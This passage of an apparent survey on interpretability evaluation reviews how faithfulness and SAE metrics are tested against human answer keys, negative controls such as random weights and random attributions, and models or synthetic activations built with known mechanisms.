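This makes validity easy to achieve, perhaps too easy. Comprehensiveness perfectly measures how far the probability falls when someone deletes the cited words, but critics doubt whether that fall shows what the model relies on when it reads whole reviews. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, are part of the claim or part of its measurement. Much of the criticism of deletion metrics concerns those choices.

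Their framework also covers only metrics that run an unchanged model on altered inputs, which excludes tests on circuits. Similar ambiguities arise inside models, however. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the right answer's lead over the alternative shrank by 27%. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The first result supports the claim that these neurons matter to the answer, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital.

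### Published analyses as an answer key

Human answers could be treated as the ground truth by convention, but the words people mark as important are a poor guide to what a model used. People tend to welcome explanations that match their own reasoning, and Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, expect such explanations to help a new translation metric gain acceptance. That benefit comes from the explanations being plausible. Expert analyses of a model's internals are a more serious candidate for ground truth because they rest on experiments.

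Haklay and colleagues used six published circuit analyses as an answer key. They built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to run experiments on each component of a known circuit and describe what the component does. Another model, GPT-5, compared these descriptions with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but some mismatches turned out to be faults in the answer key. One published analysis describes a head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. In 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The label may still be fair for the sentences in the original study, in which case it describes what the head does on that task but not in general.

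A high score could also come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary and John sentences without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their functions. Its descriptions during the evaluation had shown little sign of this knowledge, since most did not use the published terms and some were wrong. To test how much Claude relied on the evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was not working from memory alone. Below that level accuracy barely changed, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled results.

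Haklay and colleagues also propose a metric that doesn't need a published explanation to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They measure the distance between two heads by swapping the weights that determine where each head attends, separately swapping those that determine what it writes, and averaging the resulting changes in the model's predictions. A proposed grouping of heads then gets a silhouette score from −1 to 1, which is high if heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. Across five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18.

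In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the experts' groupings. In the fifth, the Pythia-160M task with the doubtful "previous-token" label, there was almost no relationship (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Either the metric or the answer key could be wrong there. The metric also checks only which heads belong together, so describing correctly grouped name mover heads as detecting punctuation would not lower an agent's score.

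### Human labels for chains of thought

For written reasoning, the most direct human answer key is a label for whether each chain of thought is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) provides labels from two experts, who worked in several rounds and reached a final agreement of 81.0 to 97.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect. As with the language-model judges discussed earlier, close agreement establishes reliability but not validity.

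Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared these labels with several metrics and found that 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Calling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful matched the labels at least as well as any purpose-built metric did. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators could plausibly see whether an answer was correct, so the labels may partly record mistakes in reasoning rather than a mismatch between the reasoning and the computation. A language model that graded the chains agreed with the labels better than correctness alone did, but it also judged from the text and may have looked for the same signs of honest reasoning as the annotators.

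One standard metric removes each written step of a reasoning chain in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful chain. But when one chain labelled faithful was compared with one labelled unfaithful, the faithful chain scored higher only 34.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Visible mistakes cannot fully explain this, because the figure was 33.3% among chains with correct answers.

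Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem often reaches the answer even with a step missing, while an argument built around an answer fixed in advance is more easily broken by removing a step. If so, the metric tests whether the answer depends on the written steps, while the annotators judged something different, whether the steps seemed to be how the model got there. When a problem is easy enough for the model to solve without writing anything down, its chain of thought could fail the metric's test and still seem to the annotators to be how it reached the answer.

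## Negative controls: explanations known to be wrong

Negative controls are the least demanding way to avoid the regress. They are explanations that researchers know in advance cannot be good. The simplest example is a set of importance scores from a random number generator, which cannot describe a classifier because the generator had no access to it.

### Diagnosticity and random attributions

In symbols, the diagnosticity that Chan and colleagues estimate for a metric F is

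D(F) = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are two explanations of the same output. Since nobody can guarantee the order of a pair, Chan and colleagues settle for pairs in which u is very probably better. For v, they give every word a random score between 0 and 1. For u, they use LIME, word omission or one of two methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers representing each word. They prove that if u is better with a probability above 1 − ε in every pair, the estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity.

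The experiment used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. For the language model BERT, comprehensiveness ranked the real method's attribution higher in 77% of pairs, and sufficiency did so in 74%. A third metric, which checks whether removing the single most important word changes the predicted class, did so in only 8%. Removing one word rarely changes the class, so most pairs ended in a tie. Ties count as failures, so the low figure does not mean that the metric ranks noise higher.

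Nobody has measured ε. Chan and colleagues infer that it is small because the real methods consult the model and the random generator does not, but a method can consult a model and still misdescribe it. When comprehensiveness failed to prefer the real attribution, the metric may have been wrong, or the attribution may have been no better than noise. LIME and word omission also work by altering the text, as comprehensiveness does, so some of its success may reflect the similarity that Ju and colleagues criticised. (A later variant, causal diagnosticity, obtains its pairs by editing the model.)

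Even if the assumption holds, a metric can score explanations above random ones and still misrank two serious candidates. Suppose a classifier reads the review "The plot is dull and the ending is a mess" and relies on "dull" and "ending", perhaps because complaints about endings were common in its training data. Method A correctly cites both words, while method B cites "dull" and "mess". The metric counts how many of the cited words express an opinion, without running the classifier. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten words at random. The metric scores B above 44 of them and A above 28, so if each method supplies half of the test pairs, the estimated diagnosticity is 80%. But the metric always ranks B above A, so a developer using it to choose between the two methods would pick the wrong one.

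Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, similarly tested metrics for written explanations. Their classifier decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. A second model writes an explanation, normally from the picture, the sentence and the classifier's label. To make explanations that were almost certainly worse, they let this model see only one of the three.

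One established metric scores an explanation by how much it helps another model predict the classifier's label, with a correction for explanations that reveal the label. It failed the control because explanations written from the label alone scored higher (0.068) than those written from all three inputs (0.047). The researchers' own metric rewrites the sentence to match the explanation and checks whether the classifier's label changes accordingly. It passed, with 0.126 for the complete inputs and at most −0.055 for the others. But METEOR, which measures word overlap with a human-written explanation, also passed, with 0.245 for the complete inputs and at most 0.233 for the others. METEOR does not use the classifier, so a metric that measures plausibility can pass this control.

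### Randomised networks

Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this for saliency maps, which are attributions that highlight parts of an image. The paper's simplest example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A gradient-based explanation of this function is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. An explanation that stayed the same would not help reveal what the weights do.

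Their first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to both the weights and the training data. These tests evaluate explanation methods, but the results also bear on metrics. The same review notes that both methods had performed very well on other metrics, and a high faithfulness score is suspect if the map does not depend on the model.

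*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to the whole field, listing cases in which attributions, SAEs and circuits yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study with a similar result, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some seemed to respond to the emotions shown.

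Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, inferred from a limited number of measurements. Researchers should first state which questions about the model the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's true answer to q, answer predicted by e)

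They should report how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that a random network of the same design would have produced an equally good result. To test this, they apply the same method to B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

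The paper applies this test to probes. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, and researchers often take its success as evidence that the network represents that property. Probes on every layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from their random counterparts. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves, and random layers preserve it.

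The choice of alternative therefore determines what the test can establish. In an experiment on predicting the locations of place names, researchers kept the trained word vectors of the model Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers that process them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45 (where 1 is perfect prediction), and the last random layer gave about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that they add geographic information to what the word vectors already contain. Comparing the trained model with guessing would not have separated the layers' contribution from that of the word vectors.

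### Floors and ceilings for probes

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg calculated floors for four published studies of language models and of a network trained on the board game Othello. For text, the simple features were mostly short runs of letters or words. For Othello, they recorded which player placed each disc but not which discs were later flipped. The table gives R² for the New York locations and accuracy for the rest.

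| Property | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Locations within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender, education and status of chatbot users | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

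The truth probes did well on a subject they were not trained on, where the wording learned in training was no help. The probes for user attributes barely beat the text, but the conversations had been written to reveal those attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents those attributes. The Othello rows show that a score below the floor should be interpreted cautiously, because it may reflect only the probe and the way it describes the board. A linear probe for black and white discs does worse than the simple features, but a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92% of the headroom.

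The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the studies' true effects differ. On a new kind of data, the R² of a probe for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, not because the network's representation had deteriorated. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the network recovered about the same share of the headroom (0.78 before, 0.82 after).

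Garg could compute the ceiling exactly there because the data came from a known formula. For the published language-model probes, the ceiling is unknown and Garg sets it to 1, which can only understate the share recovered. An incomplete list of simple features makes the floor too low, which overstates the share. Floors and ceilings also don't show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds.

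### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if standard scores measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, they should drop sharply when the encoder or decoder is random. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions: one with a fixed random decoder, one with a fixed random encoder, and one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction).

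They compared four scores:

- **Explained variance:** the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.
- **Interpretability:** how accurately a language model can predict, from a written description of a feature, which texts activate it.
- **Sparse probing:** how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment.
- **Causal editing:** whether swapping feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

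These are the results for one common SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active at a time:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

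The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, and the one with a near-random decoder scored 0.88. Some features of the SAEs with restricted training had convincing descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs score higher on sparse probing because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

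The conclusion that the handicapped SAEs match the trained ones is too strong. No single handicapped version matches them on every score in the table. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three training runs per version, the comparisons that showed no significant difference are weak evidence of equality.

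The SAE with the near-random decoder could also still learn useful directions. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. A decoder direction can therefore keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction. The two versions with fixed parts are cleaner controls, and they score much further below the trained SAE on explained variance and causal editing. But they come within 0.09 of it on sparse probing, so a good sparse probing score is little evidence that training found the model's own features.

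A second experiment tested explained variance directly, on artificial activations. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The researchers gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200, where a match required a similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

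When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance (the full range over both settings was 67 to 73%). TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, where its handicapped versions again came close to the trained one. The artificial features also occurred independently, which real features probably do not. Still, one such case refutes the claim that high explained variance guarantees an SAE has found the true features.

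### What passing and failing establish

Negative controls are better at refuting a metric than at confirming it. A failed control either refutes the metric or limits what can be concluded from its score. For example, explained variance still measures how well an SAE reproduces activations, but it does not show that the SAE's features are correct. Korznikov and colleagues therefore recommend training the handicapped versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each metric separately, rather than giving a single pass or fail verdict. They present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

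A failed negative control is good evidence against a method only if the control is sound. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of randomising a model depend on the images. The study used images containing more than one object and trained networks to classify them by only one, such as the digit or the shape. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on these images. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network.

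Passing a negative control shows only that a metric meets a minimum standard, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". In its example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with neither component always outputs 0, so it serves as a negative control. A metric that checks whether a circuit's output matches the network's will correctly reject this circuit, but it gives a perfect score to A alone, to B alone and to both together.

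Further experiments can separate the three circuits. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but the circuit that contains only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A. The first metric's shortcoming is easy to see here because the network's designers wrote down its mechanism in advance.

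## Models and data built with a known mechanism

Researchers can satisfy premise 3 of the regress argument by choosing the explanation first and building a model or dataset around it. This is easy for a network with two components, but they have also done it for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and for artificial activations with thousands of features.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

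A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which its layers read from and add to in turn. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. RASP is a small programming language with operations that correspond to attention heads and MLPs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training.

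One of their programs works out, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line sets `is_x` to 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

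Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It draws a graph of the operations, then lists the values each operation can produce, which are finite because the vocabulary and input length are limited. Next it translates each operation separately. The first line of the example becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. The other two lines become a single attention head, which gives equal weight to every selected position and almost none to the rest. The head writes the average of `is_x` over the selected positions. Tracr then assigns these blocks to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

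The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including each token's identity and position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The model has four layers because attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing.

### Scoring a proposed circuit

Suppose someone runs a circuit discovery method on this model. Its input embedding, four layers and output make six nodes, with 15 possible connections from an earlier node to a later one. The program uses four of them:

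- embedding to first MLP, which carries the tokens
- first MLP to second attention layer, which carries `is_x`
- embedding to second attention layer, which carries the positions
- second attention layer to output, which carries the answer

Discovery methods usually rank the connections and keep those above some threshold. A common score for the ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For example, a method might rank 4 true and 11 false connections by putting three true ones first, then two false ones, then the last true one. This puts 42 of the 44 pairs of true and false connections in the right order, so the AUC is 0.95.

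A method could easily miss the connection that carries the positions. Positions are the same in every input of a given length, so swapping in the signal from another input of the same length changes nothing. Setting the signal to zero, however, would stop the head from telling earlier positions from later ones. Even when researchers know the program, they have to decide what counts as removing a connection before they can say whether this one belongs in the correct explanation.

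Testing a discovery method tests a metric only indirectly. Many methods search for the circuit that scores best on some faithfulness metric, so when they return the wrong circuit, either the search or the metric could be the cause. A direct test would apply the metric to the true circuit and to altered copies of it, and check that the true one scores best.

Compiled models are unusually tidy, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more like trained ones by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix, penalizing changes to any layer's output. In the model that counts "x", the residual stream shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

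When a compiled model that sorts numbers was compressed in the same way, it still sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled model stores each number's target position by activating one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed model seemed to store it as a single quantity. The written program therefore no longer described the network exactly, although this could not be detected from the network's answers. Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, not a full validation.

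### Training a network to follow a circuit

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train new networks by gradient descent and use the training signal to make each one follow a chosen circuit. Of their 86 semi-synthetic models, 85 follow circuits from compiled programs, and the last follows a simplified version of the circuit for sentences about Mary and John.

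The researchers first assign each component of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so some heads stay outside the circuit. Training then uses interchange interventions, the kind of swap that Méloux and colleagues used to search for algorithms in their XOR networks. Both models run on one input, b, with the value of one variable, V, copied in from a run on another input, s. The network pays a penalty if the outputs differ:

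interchange loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(compiled model on b with V from s, network on b with V from s)

In the program that counts "x", V might be `is_x`. Copying its value from a text with more "x"s must raise the network's answer by as much as it raises the program's. This requirement forces the assigned components to carry the right information, but it does not constrain the unassigned ones.

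Gupta and colleagues use a network that should compute 3x + 2 to show that the interchange loss can be zero even when a node outside the circuit affects the answer. Suppose the network adds the outputs of three nodes: 3x from the node assigned to the circuit, and x + 1 and 1 − x from two spare nodes. For x = 2, the total is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8, which is right. Copying in the assigned node's output from x = 5 gives 15 + 3 − 1 = 17, the right answer for x = 5. The interchange loss is zero. But copying in only the first spare node's output from x = 5 changes the answer from 8 to 6 + 6 − 1 = 11.

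They therefore add a second penalty, the strictness loss, which applies the same swap to a spare component W and requires the answer to stay correct:

strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(correct output for b, network on b with W from s)

A third penalty covers ordinary mistakes on inputs with no swap. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed every interchange and strictness test on a separate set of inputs. Spare components often affected the output in models trained without the strictness loss, but had little effect in models trained with it.

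That result depends on how one removes a component. Replacing a spare component's output with its average had no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes had one. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely true, and that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. The strictness loss may explain the difference, because it allows a spare component to add the same constant to every answer. The chosen circuit then accounts for how the output varies between inputs, but not for everything the network needs to work.

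### Which discovery methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 main models and scored them by AUC over the connections. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) intervenes on connections one at a time and discards those with little effect. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates these effects from gradients. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradients over several points between two inputs. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and another version learns which connections to keep.

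ACDC did significantly better than every other method except attribution patching with integrated gradients. Against the basic version of subnetwork probing, the p-value was about 0.0004, and ACDC had the higher AUC in roughly 74% of comparisons between randomly drawn results. An earlier evaluation, based largely on circuits that researchers had found by hand, was inconclusive about which of these two methods was better. Plain attribution patching did poorly. But on one model, ACDC did worse than every method except plain attribution patching, and Gupta and colleagues do not know why.

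A non-significant difference across 16 models is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks. Part of ACDC's lead may come from how the models were built. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued to a perfect score, and this would handicap methods that rely on gradients. Small gradients cannot explain the whole lead, since the variant with integrated gradients did well.

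Each of these models performs a single small task and so has few features, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders on them.

### Activations made from known features

Testing an SAE calls for superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reproduces superposition without a network. Its generator produces artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space.

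It makes each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature and switches the feature on if the number is above a threshold. Some of these numbers are correlated, so certain features tend to occur together.
2. It enforces a hierarchy. There are 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features, and each parent has four children. A child can be on only if its parent is, and at most one of the four children can be on at once. "Golden retriever" needs "dog", for instance, and "dog" rules out "bird".
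3. It gives each active feature a strength, which for a child also depends on the strength of its parent.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

The activation is a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is off) and b is a constant. On average, about 34 features are on. With so many directions in 768 dimensions, some must overlap. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour.

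The SAE sees only the activations. It has room for 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to hold every feature. Two scores measure how well it recovers the truth:

- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC):** pair each of the SAE's directions with a different true direction so that the pairs match as well as possible, then average their cosine similarities, ignoring signs.
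- **F1:** treat each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature it matches best, and combine its precision and recall.

Suppose a true feature is on in 100 activations and the matching SAE feature is on in 120, including 90 of those 100. The SAE feature's precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.90, and its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82. A perfect SAE would score 1 on all three measures.

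The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with the true labels averaged 0.97. Another design, Matching Pursuit, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Korznikov and colleagues had already shown that an SAE can explain most of the variance and miss nearly all the features. This experiment goes further by showing that reconstruction can improve as recovery gets worse.

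### Testing SAE metrics on known features

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used these activations to audit metrics from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. This is the fullest attempt so far to validate interpretability metrics against known answers. Chanin could test three metrics this way:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier to detect a concept using only k of the SAE's features, and reports its accuracy.
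- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions, deletes the N SAE features that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man, deletes the N SAE features most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

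In the synthetic versions, true features replace concepts such as "doctor". A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is on. Other tasks use combinations of two or three features, since a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to "capital L or small l" inside a model. TPP uses four children of the same parent feature, and SCR uses features from different trees.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, from 15 to 45 features active at a time. Chanin assumed that the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, so tasks about rarer features serve as negative controls. A good score on those tasks would not come from features the SAE was expected to learn. Chanin also built an oracle, an SAE whose features are the 4,096 most common true ones, with exactly the right strengths.

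The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of +1 means the metric ranks the SAEs exactly as MCC does, and −1 means it reverses the order. The low, middle and high settings are k = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing, and N = 10, 100 and 500 for the other two.

| Metric | Task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Single common features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
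| Sparse probing | Combinations of common features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Single rare features (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP | Common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP | Rare features (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | Common features | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing performs best. Its correlations are positive on the tasks where they should be, and much weaker on single rare features. But it does not distinguish well between good SAEs. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE detected single common features with over 99% accuracy, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

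Sparse probing's agreement with MCC is also indirect, because MCC depends only on the decoder's directions and sparse probing never uses the decoder. Chanin tested this on a real model by shuffling the decoder of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature was paired with the wrong direction. The sparse probing score only changed from 0.858 to 0.857. The correlation in the table presumably arises because the SAEs with better encoders also had better decoders. Sparse probing would not detect a training method that improved one at the expense of the other.

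TPP does badly at its usual setting, N = 10, where its correlation with MCC is about zero. At every setting, it tracks MCC more closely on rare features than on common ones, when it should do the opposite. Chanin suggests that this pattern comes from how the SAE mixes common and rare features.

SCR seems to perform reasonably well at its usual setting, also N = 10, but its correlation changes sign as N rises. Even at N = 10, it ranks the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle keeps each true feature separate. The irrelevant attribute in these tasks consists of one or two true features, so most of the deletions at N = 10, and nearly all of them at N = 500, remove something else. An SAE that spreads the attribute over many features might gain more from extra deletions.

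Shuffling the decoder did lower the Gemma SAE's SCR score, from 0.208 to about zero. Like the opinion-word metric described earlier, SCR can pass a negative control and still rank serious candidates in the wrong order.

Results from SAEs trained on a real language model, where the true features are unknown, also suggest that TPP and SCR are unreliable. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at intervals during training. With 50 or more deletions, both metrics fell over time for all four SAEs, even though their reconstructions kept improving. With 10 deletions, SCR also fell for two of them. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics. The synthetic results alone would be a weaker basis for that advice, because SCR's correlation with MCC changed when Chanin altered the properties of the artificial features.

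### Limits of the known answers

Two metrics in the audit had no synthetic version: automated interpretability, a score based on written descriptions of features, and RAVEL, a causal editing test like the one about Paris and Japan. Artificial activations come with no text to describe and no model to edit. Chanin could therefore measure only how reliable these metrics were, not whether their scores track the true features. Repeated runs of automated interpretability on one Gemma SAE varied by only about 0.5%.

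Knowing the true features does not settle how to measure their recovery. In four of the five SAE designs, F1 fell steadily as the SAE used more features at a time. In the fifth, Matryoshka, F1 peaked at about 25 to 30 features. MCC rose slightly or levelled off over the same range. F1 is lower when features activate wrongly, but MCC measures only the accuracy of their directions. An SAE with too many active features can therefore score well on MCC even though it is poor at detecting when each feature is present.

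The choice between MCC and F1 changes the verdict on some metrics. With 500 deletions, TPP on common features has a correlation of +0.60 with MCC and −0.49 with F1. For sparse probing of single common features with k = 16, the correlations are +0.49 with MCC and −0.22 with F1. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure, arguing that each captures a different aspect of quality. This rule is lenient because it gives every metric two chances to pass.

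The better rule would depend on the SAE's purpose. Changing a model's behaviour by pushing activations along a feature's direction requires accurate directions, so MCC matters more. F1 matters more for detecting a dangerous concept, because the feature must be active at the right times. Shanklin and colleagues made a similar point about attributions.

The sparsity levels also complicate the correlations. MCC tends to rise with the number of active features, so any metric that also rises with that number will appear to track recovery. Comparing SAEs of equal sparsity would be a stricter test.

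### Circuits with proofs

All the scores so far are averages over samples. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) replaces them with claims that a solver can prove or refute. A solver is a program that searches for a counterexample to a precise mathematical statement and certifies that the statement is true if there is none. The claims cover only a fixed set of inputs, called the declared domain, and a limited decision, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote mark.

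Somani checks four properties of a circuit:

- **Equivalence:** it makes the same decision as a written program on every input in the domain.
- **Invariance:** its decision does not change with irrelevant details of the input.
- **Edge necessity:** for every connection, there is at least one input on which setting that connection to zero changes the decision.
- **Robustness:** no small change to the final activations can alter the decision.

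The last of these covers infinitely many changes, so no one could check it by trying them all. In the larger model described below, each answer's score is a linear function of the final activations, which makes an exact calculation possible. If each activation can change by at most ε, the chosen answer's lead can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two answers' weights. For example, if the lead is 1.2 and the sum is 60, the decision stays the same for any ε below 0.02.

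In a tiny transformer of about 8,000 parameters, circuits for closing quotes and brackets passed all four checks on all 128 of their inputs. A model the size of GPT-2 small was much harder. Somani first searched it for existing circuits and tested each on new prompts. A quote circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 prompts. Earlier bracket circuits were right on 247 of 256 and 255 of 256, and the search reached a perfect score only with a circuit that included all 144 attention heads. These circuits have nearly identical average scores, but a single failure refutes a claim about every input.

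Somani then changed the model so that it contained a circuit simple enough to verify. He removed its normalisation layers, replaced two attention heads with short programs and adjusted only the parts that connect those programs to the rest of the network. One of the two heads was unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the remaining program head and then to the output. It passed all four checks on 1,280 declared prompts. Each connection was necessary for 640 of them, and every decision was robust to changes of at least 0.015.

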